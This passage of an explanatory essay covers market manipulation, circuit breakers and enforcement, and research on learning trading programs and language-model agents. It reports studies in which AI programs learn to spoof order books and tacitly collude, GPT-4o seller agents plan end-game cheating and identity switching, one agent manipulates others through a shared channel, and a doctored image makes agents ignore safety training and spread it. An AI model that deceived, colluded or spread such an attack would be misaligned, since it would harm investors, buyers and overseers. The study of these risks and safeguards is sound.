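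Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) show in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that a circuit breaker can make a trading halt more likely even without panic. In their model, investors who know trading may stop are less willing to hold shares as the limit approaches, which makes prices more volatile. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) looked for a similar effect in Taiwan, which limited each share's daily price movement. Prices accelerated toward the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they accelerated toward the lower one, where fear of being unable to sell should matter most.

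US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, again at 13%, and for the day at 20%. The market fell far enough to trigger the first halt four times in March 2020, but not the second. In 2021, a review by the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. This is encouraging, but the exchanges were assessing their own rule, and they couldn't observe what would have happened on those four days without a halt. The claim that a five-second pause ended the fall in futures in 2010 is also hard to test, because prices often rebound after an extreme fall even if trading continues.

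### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

US authorities have been bringing fewer cases while saying that manipulation remains a priority. The SEC brought 303 standalone cases in fiscal year 2025, 30% fewer than the year before, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the agency had moved resources toward fraud, manipulation and abuses of trust and away from approaches that valued the number of cases and the size of penalties.

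The CFTC has reorganised its enforcement staff into two task forces, one of which handles spoofing, manipulation and insider trading. The first three of its five priorities are, in order, insider trading (including in markets where people bet on events such as elections), manipulation and disruptive trading. In May 2026 it promised not to bring a case against a firm that reports its own misconduct, cooperates, fixes the problem and repays the money, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The policy could reveal spoofing that only a firm's own surveillance would find.

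It isn't clear that the agency has the staff to do all this. Cohen (2026) reported in *Trump’s top regulator for prediction markets pledges crackdown on insider trading* that in April 2026 the agency's chairman, Michael Selig, was the only member of a five-seat commission. He told Congress of "hundreds or thousands" of investigations, which a person familiar with the matter later corrected to hundreds. A member of Congress said the staff had shrunk by 20% since the end of fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop's *AI helping downsized CFTC run smoother than ever, chairman claims*. Selig replied that the agency was working better than ever, partly because of AI and automation.

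Williams and Skrzypacz's model shows why the number of investigators matters. In their example, ending spoofing takes an expected penalty of 50 cents a share. If regulators catch one spoofer in a hundred, those caught must pay $50 a share, and if regulators catch one in two hundred, $100.

There is little public evidence that AI has made up for the lost staff. Selig has said that AI helps the agency decide where to investigate and when to send a subpoena, but he was discussing insider trading in prediction markets (Futurism, *If You Used Insider Knowledge to Score Big on Polymarket*). In April the agency's published inventory listed only three uses of AI. Selig was still describing the system as under construction in October (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). In May he had said that the CFTC might also write rules for exchanges' own use of AI (Corso,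 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*).

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposes to move the technical standard on exchanges' systems into its own rulebook and to revoke another standard, RTS 8, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*. RTS 8 requires firms whose algorithms act as market makers to sign agreements to keep quoting for much of the day. It excuses them in exceptional conditions such as extreme volatility, so it offers little protection in a crash. The FCA's *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026) invited comments until October 16, 2026.

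### Rules written for known tactics

Critics argue that conduct rules always come late. Congress banned spoofing in futures in 2010, after traders had been doing it for decades, and the first criminal conviction came five years later. The ban also does not cover related tactics, such as the Norwegians' small real purchases. Surveillance software has the same weakness when its designers build it around patterns from past cases.

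In June 2014, SEC chair Mary Jo White asked staff to draft a general rule against disruptive trading by active proprietary traders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014). It would have applied in short periods when liquidity was most vulnerable. The SEC never adopted the rule, which would have had to define aggressive trading at times when honest sellers are also in a hurry.

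Defenders of halts and limits reply that these tools work even when nobody understands the tactic. A price band stops a share at $38 whatever pushed it there, and a kill function works on a program that has learned something its owner never imagined. This is convincing for crashes and runaway programs, but most exploitation involves far smaller price moves. Winning a race for a stale quote in London was worth about £2, and predictable funds in Sağlam's study paid less than two hundredths of a percent extra. A halt sensitive enough to catch this would stop the market all day. Batch auctions would address the races for stale quotes, but only because their designers had first worked out how those races are won.

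Traders can also plan around a published limit. IMC placed its hidden bid at €73, five cents above the price at which the Amsterdam exchange would have suspended trading. The limit kept the price from going any lower, but IMC could also use it to judge how far to push the price.

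## Trading programs that learn to manipulate or collude

Rules against known tactics rest on the assumption that somebody chose to use them, but a program that learns from its own results can arrive at a tactic without anyone choosing it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and receives a numerical reward after each one, such as the profit on a trade. Over many attempts, it comes to favour the actions that have earned more reward.

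Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) note in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that the SEC has approved a NASDAQ order type that uses reinforcement learning, and that large trading platforms have begun to run bots that use it too. If a program is rewarded only for profit, its reward does not distinguish misleading orders from honest ones. Offering a lot of shares, cancelling the offer and placing a bid are each lawful on their own, so a designer could permit all three without noticing that together they can amount to spoofing.

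### Learning to spoof

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, worked out when this sequence would be most profitable. In their model, a market maker uses a learning program to set its quotes and doesn't include spoofing among the program's options. At each step, the program's inputs are the number of shares it holds and whether the order book is buy-heavy (imbalance *I* above one third), sell-heavy (*I* below minus one third) or neutral. The program maximizes expected wealth minus a penalty for holding more or fewer shares than the market maker prefers.

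Suppose the program has to buy shares to get back to the preferred level, and the book is as in the earlier spoofing example, with 400 shares at the best bid and 200 at the best ask. Offering another 1,000 shares at the best ask would turn this neutral book sell-heavy. If other traders then hurried to sell, the program's next bid would be more likely to trade.

Cartea and colleagues used NASDAQ data from April 2023 to check whether traders respond this way. They measured how often orders to sell immediately arrived in each kind of book and how large those orders were, then multiplied the two to get the number of shares sold per second.

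| Company | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 39 | 18 | 8 |
| Amazon | 28 | 18 | 12 |
| Cisco | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Intel | 19 | 10 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| Tesla | 19 | 35 | 64 |

Cartea and colleagues conclude that traders sell more when the book is sell-heavy, but their figures support this for only four of the six companies. In Microsoft and Tesla, sell orders came more often when the book was sell-heavy but were so much smaller that fewer shares changed hands. Spoofing might still work there, because a sell-heavy book has relatively few bids waiting, so a new bid may reach the front of the queue sooner. Cartea and colleagues report that spoofing would be the best strategy in all six stocks for some range of penalties.

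The size of the penalty matters because the large order may trade. The program in the example is trying to buy, so if somebody buys the 1,000 shares it is offering, its position moves further from its preferred level. A program with a heavy penalty for unwanted positions won't take that risk. The more tolerant the market maker is of such positions, the more often its program will spoof. A narrower spread makes spoofing less attractive, because buying immediately at the ask then costs little more than waiting.

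Sometimes the program gains when its large order does trade. It can sell the 1,000 shares, then quickly buy them back with a bid while the tilted order book is still drawing in sellers. *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025), an Oxford thesis with a later version of the model, calls both tactics manipulation but reserves "spoofing" for cases where the program is better off if its large order doesn't trade. The US ban on spoofing requires an intent to cancel the order, so it might not cover selling and buying back, even if a human trader did it on purpose.

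This result concerns the best strategy in a model and doesn't depend on any one learning method. Any program that finds the best strategy will spoof when the conditions hold, but a real program may never find it. The study also doesn't establish how tolerant real market makers are. The other traders in the model keep reacting to the order book the same way however often the program fools them. In Williams and Skrzypacz's model of spoofing, by contrast, more spoofing makes others trust cancelled orders less, which reduces the profit.

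Cartea and colleagues also considered two market makers using learning programs. Programs that learned while trading with each other avoided working against each other. Either each took advantage of the order book the other had tilted, or only one did. Programs that had finished learning beforehand sometimes got in each other's way, depending on how many shares each held at the start.

### Holding back without an agreement

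Programs that help each other spoof are still exploiting other traders. Learning programs might also make money together by competing less with each other. Economists call this tacit collusion when competitors hold back without an agreement because each expects the others to retaliate if it competes harder. Unlike exploitation, collusion benefits all the programs involved, at the expense of the traders on the other side.

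*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives a simple example of a market with two trading programs. The shares and dollars are added here. Both programs know that a share is worth $1 more than its price. Every 1,000 shares bought raises the price by 47 cents, and both programs pay the price that results from their combined order.

| | Shares bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
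| Both compete | 707 each | 67 cents | $236 each |
| Both hold back | 530 each | 50 cents | $265 each |
| One holds back, the other cheats | 530 and 795 | 62.5 cents | $199 and $298 |

When both programs compete, neither can earn more by changing only its own order. Each would earn $29 more if both held back, but then either could earn another $33 by cheating. Holding back lasts only if cheating leads to later losses. If one round of competition followed, the cheater would gain $33 and lose $29, leaving it $4 ahead, so it would take two rounds to deter cheating.

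Programs in a real market can't see who placed which order, so they have to detect cheating from the price. Dou and colleagues studied how they might do this. In their model, a few well-informed traders buy or sell a new asset in each period, knowing what it will be worth at the end. They trade alongside noise traders and a large group of investors who ignore news about the asset and buy when it looks cheap compared with its usual value. A market maker sets the price, weighing the cost of holding inventory against the risk of getting the price wrong.

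Dou and colleagues then replaced the informed traders with programs that use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of estimated profits for every order size in every situation, which is defined by the last period's price and asset value and the current asset value. After each trade, the program moves the entry for that order and situation toward the profit just made plus its estimate of later profit. It usually places the order with the highest entry and sometimes a random one, and the random orders become rarer over time. Across a wide range of settings, the programs earned more than they would have by competing, even though they had no information about one another.

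In some of these settings, the programs learned to punish cheating. Early on, large orders seemed most profitable because the other programs were ordering at random. Once every program was placing large orders, the price moved almost all the way to the asset's value, and their estimated profits fell. Through occasional random orders, the programs then found that small orders earned more after periods in which the price had moved only moderately. They all began placing small orders in those situations, which kept the price moves moderate. After a large price move, each program still found large orders more profitable, so when one program cheated and moved the price sharply, all of them traded aggressively.

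The programs can punish cheating only if they can detect it from the price. If noise traders are very active, a jump in the price may have nothing to do with the other programs. The group of investors who ignore news also has to be large. Without them, the informed programs have to trade cautiously to avoid giving away what they know, and the price is a poor guide to how aggressively anyone is trading.

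Outside these conditions, the programs still made extra profits, but for a different reason. In the example, suppose noise traders randomly buy or sell 1,000 shares, moving the price by another 47 cents. A program that competes makes $569 with good luck and loses $98 with bad luck. If both hold back, each makes $515 with good luck and $15 with bad luck. After a run of bad luck with large orders, a program lowers its estimate of their profit and stops placing them, so the estimate is never corrected. After good luck, it keeps placing them, and the estimate drifts back toward the average. Large orders have more variable results, so the programs are more likely to abandon them. They all end up ordering too little, which happens to raise their profits.

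Dou and colleagues call collusion sustained by punishment "artificial intelligence" and collusion that comes from a learning bias "artificial stupidity". Less noise raises profits that depend on punishment but lowers those that come from the bias. More patient programs collude better when they rely on punishment, but patience makes little difference to the bias. According to a March 2025 draft by Dou and colleagues, programs that use punishment profit mainly from investors who ignore news, while programs with the learning bias profit mainly from noise traders.

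### Collusion or poor learning

Some critics object to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement when Dou and colleagues say that there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection to the word is fair, especially for the learning bias, but the investors on the other side still get worse prices.

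A more serious objection is that the extra profits come from simple programs in small markets. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (Pastushkov 2024) summarises an earlier study by Cartea and co-authors. The programs in that study didn't condition their orders on past prices, since real traders can't see what their rivals are doing. They kept prices above the competitive level only if they all used the same learning method and started at the same time. With five or more competitors, prices became competitive. The programs were also very slow to learn to do anything else. Cartea and co-authors concluded that such collusion was too unlikely in financial markets to concern regulators.

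Pastushkov reached the opposite conclusion with 100 programs. Each chose how much of its wealth to spend on an asset whose owners would sell a fixed number of shares at any price. If all the programs spent less, they got the same number of shares more cheaply, and they often learned to do this. But holding back is unusually rewarding when sellers accept any price. In a real market, owners could wait to sell, or another buyer could arrive.

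Dou and colleagues gave all their programs the same learning method and settings. They consider this helpful for collusion but not necessary, and point out that real firms may build on similar models from the same suppliers. They also argue that no firm would want to adopt a better program, because its rivals would soon do the same and everyone's profits would disappear. This argument is weak because Budish and colleagues described the same situation in the race for stale quotes, and there each firm still bought a faster connection, although all of them ended up worse off.

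Other studies suggest that programs collude less when they learn better. Pastushkov cites Asker and co-authors, who found that programs didn't collude if they also worked out what they would have earned from actions they hadn't taken. He also cites simulations in which programs with neural networks stopped colluding in larger markets. But in other simulations he cites, market makers with neural networks still charged wide spreads.

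Whether the programs punish cheating affects both what a regulator should do and how easily rivals can exploit them. If their profits come from a learning bias, a rival can trade more aggressively and take some of those profits without retaliation, even though the programs look like a cartel.

### Forcing a program to cheat

Tran and Yu tested directly whether programs punish a rival for cheating. They copied a simulated market while it was running, forced one program in the copy to cheat for a single period, and compared what its rival did in the copy and the original. Both versions used the same random numbers, so any difference came from the cheating. They did this in a trading market and in a game where two firms set prices for competing products.

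Tran and Yu tested Q-learning programs and large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They trained some small language models with reinforcement learning, including Qwen3-0.6B, and gave another thirteen only written instructions. On the scale below, 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel.

| Program | Market | Position on the scale | Rival's response to cheating | Does cheating pay? |
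|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Product pricing | 0.73 | Cuts its price by 1.3 times as much | No |
| Q-learning | Trading | 0.86 | None | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained with its own copies | Trading | 1.18 | None | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copies its last price | Product pricing | 1.17 | None | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that cheats | Product pricing | 1.16 | Matches the price cut | No, in four of nine runs |

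The Q-learning programs in the trading market came close to acting as a cartel, but a cheater could gain 23% of a period's competitive profit without retaliation. Tran and Yu traced this to the learning bias that Dou and colleagues had described. With a tenth of the noise, the rival did respond, but cheating was still profitable. This doesn't disprove Dou and colleagues' account of punishment, because they think punishment requires many investors who ignore news, and Tran and Yu's market has none.

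The language model in the trading market had learned an even simpler habit of ordering a quantity equal to the asset's value, which its instructions stated. This looked like collusion in a market with twice the usual noise trading, where a cartel member would order about 1.06 times the asset's value. But the model placed the same orders when it was the only informed trader and had no one to collude with.

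Most of the models that received only instructions barely adjusted their orders to the amount of noise trading. Qwen3-8B scored −5.10 in a quiet market, far more aggressive than competition, and 1.37 in a busy one. A researcher who had tested only the busy market might have reported collusion. GPT-5.5, which reasoned at length before trading, stayed close to competition in both. Tran and Yu found that no language model punished a rival in the trading market unless told to.

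The pricing results show most clearly the danger of judging programs by their profits. Against a rival that copied its last price, Qwen3-0.6B learned to keep its price high because the rival would copy any cut. That rival never cut first, so the model never learned to respond to a cut. Against a rival that cheated, it learned to match the cheater's cuts. When Tran and Yu paired each version with its own copy, both pairs charged twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. A 10% price cut was profitable in the pair that had never met a cheater but lost money in the other. Enforcement was fragile even in the version trained against a cheater, since cuts of up to 5% were still profitable and several training runs produced no enforcement.

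The models' responses were a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did match price cuts, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Some open models mentioned retaliating in up to 16% of responses but never did so. When traders based on Qwen3-8B could message each other, they usually proposed acting together but then ignored cheating. Investigators who rely on emails to prove a human trader's intent, as the SEC did with Athena, would have to treat a language model's notes more cautiously.

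Tran and Yu warn against concluding that language models can't collude. The models they trained were small, and they tested only one of the strongest available models at full effort. They could also have missed a program that punished only repeated or very large cheating.

### Language models in a classic market experiment

Language models may also depart from competitive prices because they bargain badly. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated the economist Vernon Smith's 1962 experiment, which showed that small groups of people quickly find the competitive price even though none of them knows it beforehand.

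The market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each buyer had a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum, both ranging from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Competition should produce six trades at $2.00, for a total gain of $7.50 a round. The programs took turns at random, either improving on the best bid or ask or accepting it, much as in a limit order book. Struski and colleagues ran five rounds with each of three models and repeated the experiment ten times. They measured how widely prices varied around $2.00, as a percentage of that price, and how much of the possible gain the traders realised.

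| Traders | Price scatter, round 1 | Price scatter, round 5 | Gains realised, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith's experiment) | 11.8% | 3.5% | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |

Struski and colleagues were surprised that the smallest model did best. The GPT-5.4 traders kept improving their offers by a cent at a time and often failed to close the gap, so they made only two to four trades a round. In the fourth round they realised 36% of the possible gain, or $2.70.

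Matching human efficiency isn't hard in this kind of market. Aldridge recounts a 1993 study by Gode and Sunder in which programs that bid at random, but never at a loss, came close to it. The market's rules accounted for most of that efficiency, so it is striking that two advanced models left about 30% of the gains unrealized after five rounds. The instructions may partly explain this result, since they told the models to maximize profit but not how to balance a better price against the risk of not trading.

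Researchers often treat prices that stay above the competitive level, or that fall only in tiny steps, as signs that programs are colluding. Struski and colleagues warn that tiny steps can be misleading. GPT-5.4 cut prices this way without any sign of a cartel, and its average price ended below $2.00. Tran and Yu's method avoids the problem by checking how a rival responds to cheating.

### From simulations to real markets

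Simulations can show that a program may learn to spoof or collude without being told to, but not how often this happens on real exchanges, because the result depends on which traders the model includes. In *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025), a learning market maker and a learning trader push a share's price further and further above what the news justifies, without communicating. Both own shares and value them at the latest price, so both record a gain whenever it rises. The price drifts up if purchases raise it more than sales lower it. For example, if purchases and sales are equally frequent, and a purchase adds 1% while a sale takes off 0.5%, the price rises by about a quarter of a percent per trade on average. The proof covers a class of learning methods, but the model rules out short selling, which Foscari and colleagues justify by reasoning that short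 positions cancel out across the market. In a real market, though, a short seller who noticed the overpricing could profit by betting against it, and those orders would lower the price.

The programs also need a lot of practice. Tran and Yu's Q-learning programs played for millions of periods. A program trading once a second would take about 43 trading days to play a million periods, and its rivals would probably change their own programs in that time. Language models start with more general knowledge, but the ones Tran and Yu trained still learned only what they already tended to try. They almost never tried the price war that would have deterred a cheating rival, so they never learned it unless Tran and Yu forced it on them during training.

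Detecting trading programs that have learned to collude would be harder still on a real exchange, because wide spreads or timid trading could also come from caution, bad news or poor programming. Tran and Yu suggest putting a deployed program into a replica of its market and forcing its rivals to cheat on the suspected cartel, or comparing similar markets where somebody cheats with ones where nobody does.

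EU firms already have to test their trading programs away from the live market, but a test that replays past orders can miss spoofing. The recorded traders can't respond to a fake offer, so spoofing earns nothing and the program may never try it. Once the program is live and still learning, other traders will respond. A useful test would need simulated traders that read the order book and can be fooled by fake offers.

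## Does the record apply to AI agents in general?

The language models in Tran and Yu's simulated markets weren't built for trading. Companies also use such models to build AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as comparing offers, bargaining with a seller and paying. As more people let agents buy and negotiate for them, the agents will increasingly deal with one another, and some researchers expect the history of trading programs to repeat itself. Their argument has four steps:

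1. Others will model a program that behaves regularly, and exploit it.
2. Widely used AI agents will behave regularly, and copies of one model will be regular in the same way.
3. Agents that exploit one another become defensive or brittle, and a shock to some of them can spread to the rest.
4. Financial markets contained these problems with institutions that AI agents elsewhere mostly lack.

### Who draws the comparison

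The fullest version of the argument comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation. It uses the 2010 Flash Crash as a case study of a feedback loop, in which programs react to one another's actions and drive a price further than any of them would alone. Hammond, Chan and colleagues write that fast trading programs didn't cause the crash but contributed to it "through their exploitation of temporary market imbalances". This goes further than the published version of the study they cite, by Kirilenko and colleagues.

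Hammond and colleagues make the better point, in a footnote, that programs that read the same signals and follow similar strategies may all try to sell at once. They argue that this could become much worse if a few AI models made the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. That danger doesn't depend on exploitation. The foundation also conceded, in its announcement *New report: Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, that most of the dynamics the report describes "have not yet emerged".

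The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) deals only with finance and sets out the views of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. The committee worries that AI trading models acting with little supervision might find weaknesses in other firms' strategies and exploit them in ways that start or amplify price moves. It also suggests that models might learn that they profit from market stress and act to make it more likely.

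An invented example shows how that could happen. A market-making program earns $1,000 on a calm day and $20,000 on a day of stress, when spreads are wide. Stress normally comes one day in a hundred. If the program withdraws some of its quotes, it gives up $200 a day, but the chance of stress rises to three in a hundred. Its average daily profit rises from $1,190 to $1,370, so a program rewarded only for profit would learn to withdraw quotes.

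The same example suggests why this may happen slowly. Market stress is so rare that the program would need to try each approach for about 1,700 trading days, or some 14 years in all, before it could clearly distinguish the difference from luck. It could learn much faster in a simulation, but only if the simulated market reacted realistically to missing quotes.

The committee presented all this as a possibility. As of April 2025, autonomous trading models didn't appear to be in widespread use, and the British financial firms surveyed described only 2% of their uses of AI as fully autonomous. The committee added that AI could make prices more accurate and help firms manage risk, and that rules against manipulation already exist. But about half of the surveyed firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, so they might not notice if a trading program had learned to favor crises.

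### Whether AI agents will be predictable

Markets provide strong evidence that others exploit programs that behave predictably. In Sağlam's study, investors whose orders were more predictable paid more to trade, and two Norwegian traders independently worked out how to move Timber Hill's automated quotes. AI agents that bargain could be just as easy to predict.

Suppose a buyer's agent may spend up to $1,000 on a used laptop. It opens at $500, then raises its offer to the midpoint between $500 and the seller's price. The seller would accept anything above $600. If the seller asks for $900, the agent offers $700, which is $100 above the seller's minimum. A seller who knows the rule asks for $1,400 and gets an offer of $950, which is $350 above the minimum.

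The seller can't push this as far as a trader could. In short-term trading, nearly all of one firm's gain is another firm's loss. Here, both sides gain from any price between $600 and $1,000, and a seller who asks for too much may lose the sale. If the seller asks for $1,600, the midpoint is $1,050, and the agent walks away. Because the exploiter also loses when a deal fails, exploitation should be milder in ordinary commerce than in financial markets. But the two sides still have $400 to divide, and their interests in dividing it are as opposed as those of any two traders.

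A seller would also have to find the rule, which it could do by asking for different prices in many small deals, much as the firms in Clark-Joseph's study bought single contracts to test the queue. Suppose the failed deals cost the seller $10,000, and each buyer whose agent follows the rule then pays $250 more than they otherwise would. The search loses money if only one buyer uses the agent, but if 1,000 buyers use copies of it, the seller collects an extra $250,000. Copying therefore makes it worthwhile to look for weaknesses that wouldn't be worth finding in a single person.

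There are good reasons to expect many AI agents to be copies of the same few models. Hammond and colleagues point out that the best models cost so much to train that few companies can make them, while running another copy of a finished model is easy. Even models from different companies learn from much of the same data. Hammond and colleagues also describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which groups of agents played a repeated game where everyone does better if all cooperate but each is tempted not to. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and they could inherit strategies that had worked for earlier generations. Agents based on Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. Those based on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those based on Gemini were often below 60%. Knowing which model an agent ran on would have helped predict its behavior,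 at least in this simple game.

Language models, however, are much less regular than a program that buys 200 shares a minute. Their replies depend on the user's instructions, the conversation so far and partly on chance. Small changes in a market can also change their behavior completely. Tran and Yu found that one model competed far too hard in a quiet market and looked like a cartel member in a busy one. Companies replace their models often, so what a rival learns about a model may soon be out of date. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that new developers had recently produced strong models more cheaply, which could lead to a greater variety of models.

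Randomness protects an agent less than it protects a fund. Yang and Zhu's fund adds noise because its rivals are trying to learn the value of a share from one order. But a seller who deals with thousands of copies of an agent cares only about its average profit. If the laptop agent randomly added or subtracted up to $50 from its offer, the seller asking $1,400 would still make $350 on average. To protect itself, the agent would have to stop basing its offer on the asking price, perhaps by checking what similar laptops cost.

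### Experiments outside trading

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether AI agents exploit one another in ordinary commerce. The test was a simulated online marketplace in which all the buyers and sellers ran on GPT-4o. Sellers chose whether to make good or poor products and how to describe them, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying. Buyers then rated the seller, but the ratings took some time to appear.

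The platform fixed the prices. A seller made $4 on a good product, $1 on a poor one sold honestly and $6 on a poor one sold as good. In the last case, the buyer lost $4. In some markets, sellers could also attach a warrant, a deposit that they lost if a buyer proved the description false. The deposit on a product advertised as good was $8, so a seller caught cheating lost $2 on the sale. A challenge cost the buyer only $1.

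Before sellers acted, Lei and colleagues asked them questions designed to reveal whether they meant to exploit five known weaknesses of rating systems, which nobody had told them to do. In markets with ratings alone, every seller planned to take advantage of the end of the game, when bad ratings would no longer matter. About 63% of answers showed an intent to return under a new identity, and 43% an intent to cheat before the first ratings appeared. For the other two weaknesses, the figures were 23% and 16%.

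| Average of five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Poor products sold as good | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Warrants cut false sales from about one in eight to one in 33, and both buyers and sellers did better. But the sellers' conduct was not as bad as their stated plans. With ratings alone, about seven sales in eight were honest even though cheating paid more, and sellers offered 10 to 13 poor products in each round after the first. If every seller had carried out a plan to cheat at the end, that number should have jumped in the last round. The questions might also have given some sellers the idea of cheating.

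The results also varied considerably with the set-up. In a second experiment, sellers could message each other, and Lei and colleagues planted messages about rising fees, a price war or heavy debts to tempt them into cheating. With ratings alone, false sales averaged 7 to 10, fewer than with warrants in the first experiment, which had no such pressure. Lei and colleagues point out that sellers in the first experiment couldn't communicate, but they didn't test communication without pressure. Warrants nearly eliminated cheating under the fee and debt messages but made little difference in the price war (8.0 false sales with warrants and 9.8 without).

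This study is fairly good evidence that agents will exploit weak rules without being told to. It is weaker evidence that they will exploit each other's programming, because the sellers took advantage of the rating system and of buyers' reliance on it. People do this too, and Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay that found a 44% rise in negative feedback before sellers left the site. The study also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and its payoffs were designed to make cheating the most profitable choice.

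In a study by Blumenkamp and Prorok (2021), described by Hammond and colleagues, an agent whose interests partly conflicted with those of the others learned to manipulate them through a shared communication channel. This is closer to spoofing. The method works only on agents that rely on the channel, just as fake orders work only on traders that rely on the order book.

### Defence, repair and contagion

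Trading programs defended themselves in ways that raised costs for everyone. For example, sniping led market makers to widen their spreads. An AI agent that has often been cheated by sellers might demand a deposit from every stranger, or refuse to deal with small shops it doesn't recognise. Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of mistrust, because people can easily create and delete agents, and agents may be able to deceive without leaving much trace.

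Others might argue that exploitation does more good than harm. The judges who acquitted the two Norwegian traders counted the repair of Timber Hill's program in their favour. Aldridge cites studies from 2011 and 2014 showing that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, and that fast firms tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors. Hammond and colleagues describe a similar process in AI research, where programs that train by competing with one another have to fix the weaknesses the others exploit. The Go program AlphaGo became so strong this way. They worry that the process could continue after release and produce skills nobody planned. In one experiment, agents playing hide-and-seek learned to use tools and coordinate.

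The argument that exploitation is a form of repair depends on victims noticing their losses. A fund employs professionals who can compare what it paid with that day's average price and spot a cost of two hundredths of a percent. Somebody whose agent pays $950 for a used laptop has no such benchmark, and will never learn that a better agent would have got it for $700. The company that supplies the agent might notice, because it can compare thousands of purchases, and it could then repair every copy at once. But whether it does so depends on whether customers would leave over losses they can't see.

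Trading history gives less support to the idea that exploitation itself spreads shocks. For the crashes of 2007 and 2010, the evidence that similar programs reacted in similar ways is stronger than the evidence that anyone set them off. Programs trading on an exchange also share a common price. When Waddell & Reed's program sold futures, the falling price was visible to every other program monitoring the market. Two agents bargaining over a laptop don't directly affect anyone else. Aldridge likens negotiation between agents to dealer markets, in which each pair of traders finds its own price through search and bargaining. A price shock should spread more slowly in such markets.

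Other kinds of shock could still spread through the messages agents exchange. Hammond and colleagues describe an attack by Gu and co-authors (2024), in which a single doctored image made an AI agent ignore its safety training and pass the image on. In networks of up to a million agents, the number of steps needed to infect every agent grew only logarithmically with the network's size. If the number of infected agents doubled at each step, for example, one infected agent would become a million in about 20 steps.

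Errors can build up without an attacker. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the model could still answer ten questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of what remained each time. Newer models would probably lose less. These experiments are good evidence that problems can spread between agents, but no agent in either experiment profited by modeling another agent's behavior.

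### Whether markets really had better protection

AI agents lack many of the rules and checks that apply to trading programs. Aldridge notes that AI agents now have common technical standards for using tools, making payments and identifying themselves, but none for deciding who gets a scarce resource. If 500 agents want the last 20 hotel rooms in a town, no agreed rule prevents the quickest or most aggressive from winning. No one checks all the agents' actions beforehand, keeps a record of their dealings or can halt them, as brokers, regulators and exchanges do in the stock market.

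These institutions have not really contained exploitation in finance. Regulators were slow to catch spoofers, and races for stale quotes remain legal and profitable. The institutions have been better at limiting crashes and punishing the most obvious manipulators. Outside finance, laws on fraud, contracts and consumer protection still apply to people who use AI agents, and a shopping site can expel a dishonest seller. A platform could also add its own protection, as the warrants in Lei and colleagues' market show.

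Blockchains are probably a better comparison for AI agents than stock exchanges are. They have regular programs and public records but weak authorities, and sandwich bots thrived on them. Sending trades privately helped Ethereum users most, and it needed no regulator. But users had to know about the danger first. Ethereum's public ledger made the attacks easy to see, while attacks on AI agents may be much less visible.

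### Safeguards that might carry over

**Identity.** Regulators can't prove spoofing without knowing who placed each order. Hammond and colleagues propose unique identifiers for AI agents, which would also let agents build reputations. Such identifiers would have hindered the sellers in Lei and colleagues' market who planned to return under new names. But agents are harder to identify than a broker's customers, whom the broker is required to know, because anyone can copy or delete an agent. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models, cites work by Idowu and co-authors that lists shifting identities and the difficulty of working out which agent was responsible among the unsolved problems.

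An identifier that revealed which model an agent runs on could also help exploiters. A seller could look up the tactic that works best on that model before making an offer. In most stock and futures markets, traders don't see who is behind a quote, though regulators can find out. Agents might need a similar arrangement, in which a court or platform could learn the owner's identity, counterparties could see the agent's track record, and neither could see the model's name.

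Complete records let researchers measure speed races in London and let the Ontario tribunal infer spoofing from hundreds of similar trades. Records also need to connect what different agents do. *Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated exchange in which checks on individual transactions missed schemes that several agents carried out together, though the agents were instructed to play adversarial roles.

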